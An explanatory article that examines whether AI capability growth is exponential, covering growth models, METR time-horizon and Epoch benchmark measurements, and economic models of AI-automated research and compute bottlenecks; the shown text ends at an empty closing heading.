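# Is AI capability growth exponential, and what evidence would show that it is levelling off?

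## Growth shapes and the terms used to compare them

AI capability growth is the increase over time in what AI systems can do. Researchers track it mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored results, and most show fast progress in recent years. The best-known measure is the time horizon, devised by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI agent completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. In early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the leading model's horizon at about five hours of a software engineer's work. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, and the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), shows the pattern continuing.

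Researchers disagree about how AI capability will grow from here. Growth could speed up once AI systems do the research that improves AI. It could also level off, or slow because of a shortage of chips, data or good judgement about what to try.

### How developers build AI systems, and from what

A language model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed it an enormous quantity of text and code and repeatedly adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checking procedure scores the attempt,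 and the training algorithm makes behaviour that led to high scores more likely.

Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, are language models that developers have trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length in writing before answering. According to *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, more reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within the same few months. Reinforcement learning suits verifiable tasks, such as code with tests, because a computer can score them. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in deciding what to research next, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

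An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run some code, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the output to the model. This repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out.

Several inputs go into making the next system better:

- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.
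- Experiment compute is the computing capacity researchers use to test ideas, usually at a smaller scale than a full training run.
- Research labour is the thinking, coding and analysis behind the improvements, whether people or AI systems do it.
- Data includes the text for pretraining and the tasks for reinforcement learning.
- Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that yields the same capability from less compute. Labour and experiments produce it, and it then feeds into every later model.

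Analysts often multiply training compute by the gains from algorithmic progress and call the product effective compute. If a developer doubles training compute and halves the compute needed for a given result, effective compute quadruples. AI systems can themselves add to these inputs. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) lists coding, optimisation, hardware use and data curation among the parts of AI development that more capable systems can help automate.

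### Four shapes of growth

Here, A is a measure of capability and t is time. The growth rate is the gain per unit of time as a share of the current level, so a rise from 50 to 55 in a year is a growth rate of 10%. On a logarithmic chart, where equal vertical distances represent equal multiplications, the steepness of the curve is the growth rate. The formulas below follow Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), except for the bottleneck formula.

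| Shape | Formula for the gain per unit of time | Growth rate | Logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dA/dt = kA | Constant at k | Straight line |
| Superexponential, hyperbolic case | dA/dt = kA^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising | Bends upward and turns vertical at a finite date |
| S-curve (logistic) | dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K) | Close to k at first, then falls to zero | Nearly straight, then bends over and levels off at K |
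| Bottlenecked | dA/dt = the smaller of kA and c | Constant until the limit c takes hold, then falls | Straight, then flatter and flatter without becoming level |

Under exponential growth the doubling time is constant, at about 0.69/k. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold each year, as long as growth stays exponential.

Superexponential growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking. For example, a quantity that follows the hyperbola A = 4/(4 − t), with t in years, starts at 1, reaches 2 after two years, 4 a year later and 8 six months after that. At year four the formula gives infinity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Something the model leaves out must change the growth before that date. Not every superexponential process has such a date. If the monthly growth rate rose steadily from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, A would grow as e^(0.05t²),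 with t in months, which is faster than any exponential but always finite. Rising growth rates are therefore not enough to show that growth is hyperbolic.

The S-curve adds a term to the exponential that slows growth as A approaches the ceiling K. The effect is negligible while A is far below K: at one-tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 90% of its starting value. The inflection point comes at half the ceiling. Absolute gains are largest there and shrink afterwards, so an ordinary chart is steepest at that point, but on a logarithmic chart the slope has already halved. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the textbook example of an epidemic, in which infections multiply until most people have caught the disease and few are left to infect. It also describes the airspeed record as a series of S-curves. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved, reached their limits and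 gave way to a better type, until nobody had enough reason to build the next. While the replacements kept coming, the limits of one engine type were a poor predictor of how fast aircraft could eventually fly.

Growth must end somewhere, but this fact is not very informative, because the ceiling could lie just above present systems or, as Ord points out, many orders of magnitude higher. The early part of the curve looks almost the same in either case.

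A bottleneck is an input that limits progress however much the other inputs grow. If the available chips can run only so many experiments, additional researchers eventually add little. Bottlenecks have no standard formula, so the table shows the simplest version, a cap on the absolute gain per year. Once growth reaches that cap, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Ord also considers a cap on the percentage gain, which turns a superexponential process into an ordinary exponential once it reaches the cap. Unlike an S-curve, a bottleneck limits the speed of progress without setting its final level. If somebody supplies more of the scarce input, growth speeds up again.

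### Capability has no natural unit

All four definitions require A to be a number whose size is meaningful, as it is for length and mass but not for capability. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure based on the odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially.

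The two most cited measures of AI progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon, differ in the same way. The ECI combines results from many benchmarks into one score with no maximum. Epoch AI set its units by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, if models gained a steady 15 points a year, the ECI chart would show a straight line, while a chart of time horizons in hours would show an eightfold rise every year. A reader could call the same progress incremental after seeing only the first chart, or explosive after seeing only the second.

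Scores on a single benchmark have another shape again. The formula behind the index, which Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* sets out, is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α a measure of how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ the logistic function, which is itself an S-curve running from 0 to 1. As capability rises, every benchmark starts near zero, climbs and flattens near 100%, even if C rises in a straight line forever. GPT-4 in March 2023 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on a set of competition problems. By August 2025 GPT-5 scored about 90% on the competition problems and roughly a quarter on the much harder FrontierMath. Flattening scores on an old benchmark mostly show that the test has become too easy.

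Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis disputes this in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026). Lewis argues that the equal steps come from assuming that every benchmark follows the same logistic curve, apart from shifts and stretches. Without that assumption, the data can rank models but cannot determine the distances between them. Pooling more benchmarks may not help much, because twenty benchmarks with the same trend may amount to only about three independent pieces of evidence, according to *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*.

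Lewis also objects to measuring capability in hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If hours measured capability directly, the step between those two versions would have been a larger advance than the whole earlier history of computing. Lewis suggests that the exponential comes partly from the human completion times used for comparison, since the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. The argument for hours is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can do jobs twice as long may be worth about twice as much. Lewis grants that this argument has some force, but finds the link between time horizons and economic usefulness loose.

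Even an infinite time horizon can be an effect of the scale. Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures, an engineering measure that goes to infinity when reliability reaches 100%. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task tested, but it could still lack abilities that the test leaves out.

"AI capability is growing exponentially" has a definite meaning only for a named quantity, such as hours of time horizon. A more robust question is whether the pace of progress holds, rises or falls for given inputs, measured by how many months, or how much compute, it takes to get from one model's level to another's. Time and compute have natural units, and the answer doesn't depend on how the levels in between are numbered. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses this approach to estimate software efficiency from the falling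 compute needed to reach the same capability. The comparison still depends on a stable test. Lewis suspects that part of the apparent speed-up in 2024 arose because newer benchmarks concentrated on problems at which reasoning models excel.

### What "without human intervention" can mean

People who ask whether AI progress would continue without human intervention may have any of three situations in mind.

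One assumption is that nobody deliberately slows progress down, although governments and companies are aware that they could. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The present trend is direct evidence of how capabilities grow while companies compete to advance, and extending it assumes that they carry on as before, which includes spending more every year. Corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 4 Economy* (2026). Revenue is helping to pay for it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Growth could therefore falter even if nobody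 decides to restrain it. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) mentions a turn in financial markets and shortages of power or water as possible causes.

In a second situation, people stop adding money and chips, so the stock of computing hardware stays fixed and further gains have to come from better methods. The historical trend is weak evidence here because compute rose throughout the period it covers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether the loop in which AI improves AI is strong enough to accelerate with compute held fixed, and concludes that a shortage of compute for experiments could still prevent this acceleration.

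The third possibility is that people do no research labour. AI systems choose the experiments, interpret the results and build their successors, though people may still buy the chips. In Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, as The Decoder describes it, only compute limits the pace. Present practice is some way from that, because people still supply much of the direction. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The gap is narrowing in places. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research. Its success rate against human researchers rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

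AI labour already contributes to the trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress had recently become about twice as fast and attributed most of the increase, with wide uncertainty, to AI's contribution to the research, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But people were directing that work and buying more chips at the same time, so we cannot tell from the trend how fast AI systems would progress on their own, especially with a fixed stock of hardware.

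## Theory: how growth behaves when AI does AI research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better successor, which could do the same, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote this passage but object that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and that a scarce input may limit progress.

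Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a small example of how progress could speed up or slow down. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after it 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If those later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. In both cases AI does all the research and each doubling takes more papers than the last, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time the workforce doubles.

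### The growth equation

Economists describe this race with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth across a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

(1/A) · dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, meaning how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing, and the left-hand side is its growth rate. L is research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps at any one moment. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Below 1, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate a given number of researchers can achieve.

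With a fixed staff and β = 1, A rises by the same absolute amount every year. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 24 and 48.

Now suppose that L grows at a steady rate n because companies keep hiring. More labour raises the growth rate of A, and harder problems lower it. The two effects balance when A grows at the rate λn/β. If A grows faster than that, problems get harder more quickly than the extra staff can make up for, and growth slows. If A grows more slowly, growth picks up. A therefore settles into exponential growth at that rate.

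A long exponential trend in AI is not evidence of a feedback loop, because exponentially growing inputs would produce the same trend without one. Growth would then fall below exponential if the inputs stopped growing.

The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. When labour grows steadily, software efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

### What changes when AI supplies the labour

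If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L is no longer an outside quantity. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. When kA replaces L in the equation, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), which gives three cases:

- If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and the growth rate rises as A rises. Growth is superexponential, and in this equation hyperbolic.
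- If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential.
- If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. Progress continues but keeps slowing.

The table shows the length of each doubling in months when β = 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 18.2 |
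| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 22.4 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 27.6 |

At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, and the whole series ends after about 41 months. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before, and the fifth takes about 28 months.

Software can improve quickly even if each doubling takes longer than the last. Full automation would probably add so much labour at once that the first doubling would take much less time than a doubling does today. In an example from Eth and Davidson's Forethought report, the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, so each later doubling takes longer, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

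The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. The r = 1.5 column assumes that λ is 1.5, so doubling the number of researchers almost triples the pace of progress at that moment. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last, and the series ends after about 58 months. Two models with the same r can therefore differ by well over a year in when the series ends.

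The step from efficiency to labour is also an assumption. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, distinguish two kinds of software progress. If a given model takes less compute to run, the same hardware can run proportionally more AI researchers, so L rises with A almost by definition. If training takes less compute, the result is a more capable model, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the relation is proportional, which they call potentially questionable. The assumption could be too cautious, because a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one brilliant one. Ho and Whitfill (2025) similarly write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019,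 would arguably change very little.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed r under full automation, so estimates of it come from periods when people did the research. The simplest method, which follows from the steady-growth result above, is to divide the growth rate of A by the growth rate of research effort.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used this method in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) and found that a constant rate of progress took more and more research in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports their estimate that research effort grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, which compounds to a 36-fold increase. The study's main finding is that β is positive. People often cite this against an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't by itself rule one out, because β is positive in every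 case in the table above. The outcome for AI depends on whether ideas get harder to find quickly enough to cancel out a workforce that doubles whenever software efficiency does.

Erdil and colleagues studied software directly. For computer chess, they measured how much less computation successive versions of Stockfish needed to play at the same strength. Their statistical methods allow for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted neural networks. Ho and Whitfill later extended this work to language models, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort.

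| Field | Source | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a branch of optimisation) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | Erdil and colleagues | 3.5 |
| Language models, from paper counts | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 (90% range 1.1 to 3.2) |
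| Language models, from OpenAI's staff and compute | Ho and Whitfill | about 0.96 |

The two language-model estimates differ because they count different inputs. For the lower one, Ho and Whitfill divided the growth of software efficiency by a weighted average of the growth in OpenAI's computing and staff:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The growth rates are continuous annual rates, so 1.1 means efficiency roughly triples each year. The weight of 0.67 is a guess at computing's share of research spending. Counting only a company's own inputs leaves out the academic work it draws on. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would lower the denominator and raise r. Counts of language-model papers have a similar flaw, since they leave out ideas borrowed from computer vision.

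Erdil and colleagues describe a more basic problem, which is that in many datasets no measure of research effort improved the fit significantly over assuming that effort has no effect. Software and effort both appear to grow smoothly, so the data contain little information about how one responds to the other.

Computing power also grew rapidly throughout the period. Some algorithms help mainly at large scale, so progress that researchers credit to ideas may have depended on more chips. As Chan and colleagues point out, this would make estimates of r too high for a world with fixed hardware. The estimates also leave out gains from later stages of training and from better tools, which biases them downward.

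Later models often reuse these numbers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes a value of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the same study leaves hyperbolic growth possible but unproven. If models share an estimate, their agreement is not extra evidence that the estimate is right.

Chan and colleagues calculate what the paper-count estimates would imply. Across three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months. If λ is lowered to 1 and r is unchanged, this would take about 23 months. Both results hold only if no other input runs short.

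### Experiment compute as a second input

To allow for a shortage of chips for experiments, modellers replace L in the growth equation with research effort F, which depends on both labour L and experiment compute K. The choice of formula for F, called a production function, largely determines whether an explosion is possible.

In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, research effort is F = K^0.5 · L^0.5, where K is compute and L is labour. If compute stays fixed, ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the research effort, and a hundred times the labour gives ten times the effort. Each added unit of labour raises effort by less than the one before, but effort has no upper limit.

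In a complementary function, each input is of limited use without the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily one input can replace the other. Cobb-Douglas has σ = 1. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, the formula is

F = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

Starting from K = L = 1, ten times the labour gives only 1.8 times the research effort. Even unlimited labour cannot raise it above 2.

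Under Cobb-Douglas, an explosion requires r multiplied by labour's weight to exceed 1, so with equal weights r must be above 2. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two-thirds, which leaves labour about one-third. Multiplying their estimates of r by that weight puts all of them below 1. If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed human staff could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

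Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ. Chips have become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if compute and labour are good substitutes, companies should now use much more compute per employee. The paper compared prices with compute per employee at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. It estimated σ = 2.58, which makes labour an excellent substitute for compute.

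They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers learn little from small experiments and need ones close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as chips got cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour without extra experiments achieves nothing.

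Neither number deserves much weight, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of research computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The definitions may differ, but the gap is very large. A constant ratio also implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, even though the second version needs to track that number. The study does show that the disagreement is about whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models.

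Others borrow estimates of σ from elsewhere in the economy. A study of US manufacturing found a value of about 0.7 between labour and capital. If labour and compute had equal weights, that value would cap AI software progress at about six times its present pace while compute stayed fixed. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues against using such figures because they typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automation could multiply labour by many thousands. The figures also reflect the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Labs could use the extra labour to design better experiments, stop failing ones early and pursue the lines of research that need the fewest chips.

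Davidson also questions whether research needs frontier-sized experiments. Over the past ten years, training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck, though growing research staffs may have hidden a milder one. Davidson's best guess is a σ between about 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, a thousandfold rise in labour gives about 10 times the research effort, compared with 32 times under Cobb-Douglas, and no increase in labour alone could raise research effort more than 32 times. Research could then accelerate a great deal before limited compute ended the acceleration. The recent speed-up at Anthropic came without faster growth in training compute, but Davidson later judged that this counts only against the most extreme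 bottleneck view.

### Tasks that AI does not speed up

People can be a bottleneck in the same way as chips. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI does 80% of a research project ten times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at their old pace. The project finishes 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI took no time at all, the project would finish only 5 times as fast. When AI does half the work (p = 0.5), this formula is the complementary function from above, which is why that function could never exceed 2.

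Under Amdahl's law, the maximum speedup is 1/(1 − p), where 1 − p is the share of work left to people. If that share falls from 20% to 10%, the limit rises from 5 to 10. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models efficiency and capability separately. Greater efficiency lets a given amount of compute supply more AI research, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share kept halving each time software efficiency doubled, the limit would keep doubling too, and the remaining human tasks would never stop the feedback loop. The model does not include shortages of compute for experiments.

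A 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek reaches a related conclusion for software and hardware together. Chan and colleagues report that fast enough automation of research in both could in principle cause an explosion despite bottleneck tasks. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

Uneven automation can also produce acceleration that doesn't last. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, where total compute is the sum of what each part uses and AI can improve only one of them. If the parts use equal compute at first, overall efficiency can at most double, however much AI improves its part, so progress would speed up and then stall. They expect such spurts because AI will probably help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a program run faster,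 and less with designing new model architectures.

The same unevenness could arise between AI research and other work, because the feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms. These could accelerate while broader abilities, such as those needed for most jobs, lag for lack of suitable data. Faster growth in algorithmic efficiency would then be a poor guide to growth in AI capability in general.

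### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues combine the steps into a test that applies before full automation. They multiply r by how strongly research effort responds to better AI and by how strongly AI capability responds to better algorithms. If the product is above 1, AI progress can accelerate without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

The paper sets r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability on the ECI, where a 2.7-fold gain in effective compute corresponds to about 6.5 points. The loop can therefore sustain an acceleration if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Based on the productivity gains that AI engineers report, the paper estimates that the actual gain per point has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and is rising.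 Multiplying r, 6.5 and 9% gives about 0.6, below the value of 1 needed to sustain an acceleration.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also uses this model and concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The calculation can easily produce a gap this large because its least certain number is how much research effort responds to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues give a second way to estimate this response, by multiplying a factor of 0.15 to 0.3 by the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems, but they have no data on that share. If it were 10%, the product would be between 0.1 and 0.2, a shortfall as large as Naam's. Outsiders cannot yet tell how far AI research is below the threshold set by the theory.

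All of this assumes that compute is fixed. If people keep buying chips, another loop operates: better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute. This loop is slower because factories take years to build, but it can make up for a weak software loop. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), even the low returns to research that Bloom and colleagues found for the US economy would prevent explosive economic growth under full automation only if doubling all the other inputs to production raised output by about 60% or less.

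### Ceilings

Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time to run however many researchers there are. The growth equation does not include these limits, so it predicts that unlimited labour would produce infinite progress immediately.

Ord shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, the time for one trip around the feedback loop, shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the r = 1.5 example, the sixth doubling takes only about two months, while training runs can now last three months or more. Developers can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but they cannot reduce it to zero. With a minimum generation time, growth could still be faster than exponential, because each cycle could bring a larger gain than the last, but it would not reach infinity at a finite date.

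Software efficiency also has a maximum, because any task takes at least some computation. Some components are close to the limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level code that runs a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, the code can improve only by a factor of two. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. As A approaches its limits, r must eventually fall below 1, but Chan and colleagues are uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

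Multiplying the growth rate by (1 − A/A_max), the term that produces the logistic curve, adds a ceiling to the model. If r is 1, growth follows an ordinary S-curve. If r is 0.7, growth slows from the start and the ceiling slows it further. If r is 1.5, with β = 1 as before, the growth rate rises until A reaches one-third of the ceiling, then falls. With a ceiling 1,000 times above the starting point, that peak comes after more than eight of the roughly ten possible doublings, in about month 40. With a ceiling a million times above it, the peak comes in about month 41. A minimum generation time would lengthen those last months considerably. In either case, progress would still be speeding up after most of the possible doublings had happened, so acceleration alone would be little evidence against a nearby ceiling.

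## Benchmark measurements: how agent task horizons have lengthened

METR's time horizon tracks the improvement of AI agents over a longer period than most benchmarks, from GPT-2 in 2019 to the models of late 2026, because its tasks take humans from a few seconds to more than a day.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing an error in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Rewriting a program that tests trading strategies, so that it runs much faster on a graphics chip, takes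 eight hours.

METR then paid skilled professionals to do the tasks and timed them, giving them the same instructions and tools as the agents. The professionals had about five years of experience on average, and their roughly 800 attempts took 2,529 hours. A task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks, METR had no human times and used researchers' estimates.

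Each agent attempts every task several times, about eight in the original paper and six in METR's later practice. Every run counts as a success or a failure. Where the scoring program gives a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. It then fits a curve for each agent:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, σ is the logistic function, and h and β are the fitted parameters. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. β describes how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1 and about a tenth when β = 0.6.

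Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but the gap can be much larger. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* puts the first estimates of that model's horizons at 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The 80% figure was no better than those of older models. A single slope, β, has to fit tasks of all lengths, so a few failures on very short tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon even while the agent gets better at long ones.

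Finally, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the exponential growth is therefore an empirical finding rather than something built into the method.

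The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks must be hard to divide, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

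### The record from 2019 to 2026

In the original paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months (confidence interval 166 to 240 days), and the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. METR later measured o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and found its horizon well above the long-run trend, a first sign that growth had sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

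METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models on the new suite. It kept the old figures for the oldest models, because testing GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have required major changes to the software that lets an agent use tools.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
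|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old figures for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both suites show faster growth in task horizons among newer models. Growth speeds up more on the new suite because it lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

The main published horizons are below. The GPT-2 figure comes from the original suite and the others from Time Horizon 1.1.

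| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
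| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | METR's estimate: May 2026 | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR has revised individual figures several times. Its estimate for Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes on the original suite and 320 minutes on the new one. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, and Lewis cites 293 minutes for the same model.

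In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported results on new, harder tasks. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold rise each year, compared with a little more than threefold on the trend since 2019. That doubling time, about 110 days, lies between the two recent ones in Time Horizon 1.1, 131 and 89 days. The results are therefore evidence that the faster pace of recent years has continued, rather than that growth has sped up again.

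The rise from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 27 hours in November is nearly worthless for estimating a doubling time, because the interval around the 12-hour figure runs from 5 to 66 hours and the two results come from different task suites. It gives a doubling time of nearly eight months, which looks like a slowdown, while counting from about one hour in March 2025 gives a little over four months. These details matter less over the whole record, in which the time horizon grew from two seconds to 27 hours, or between 15 and 16 doublings in under eight years.

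### How far to trust the numbers

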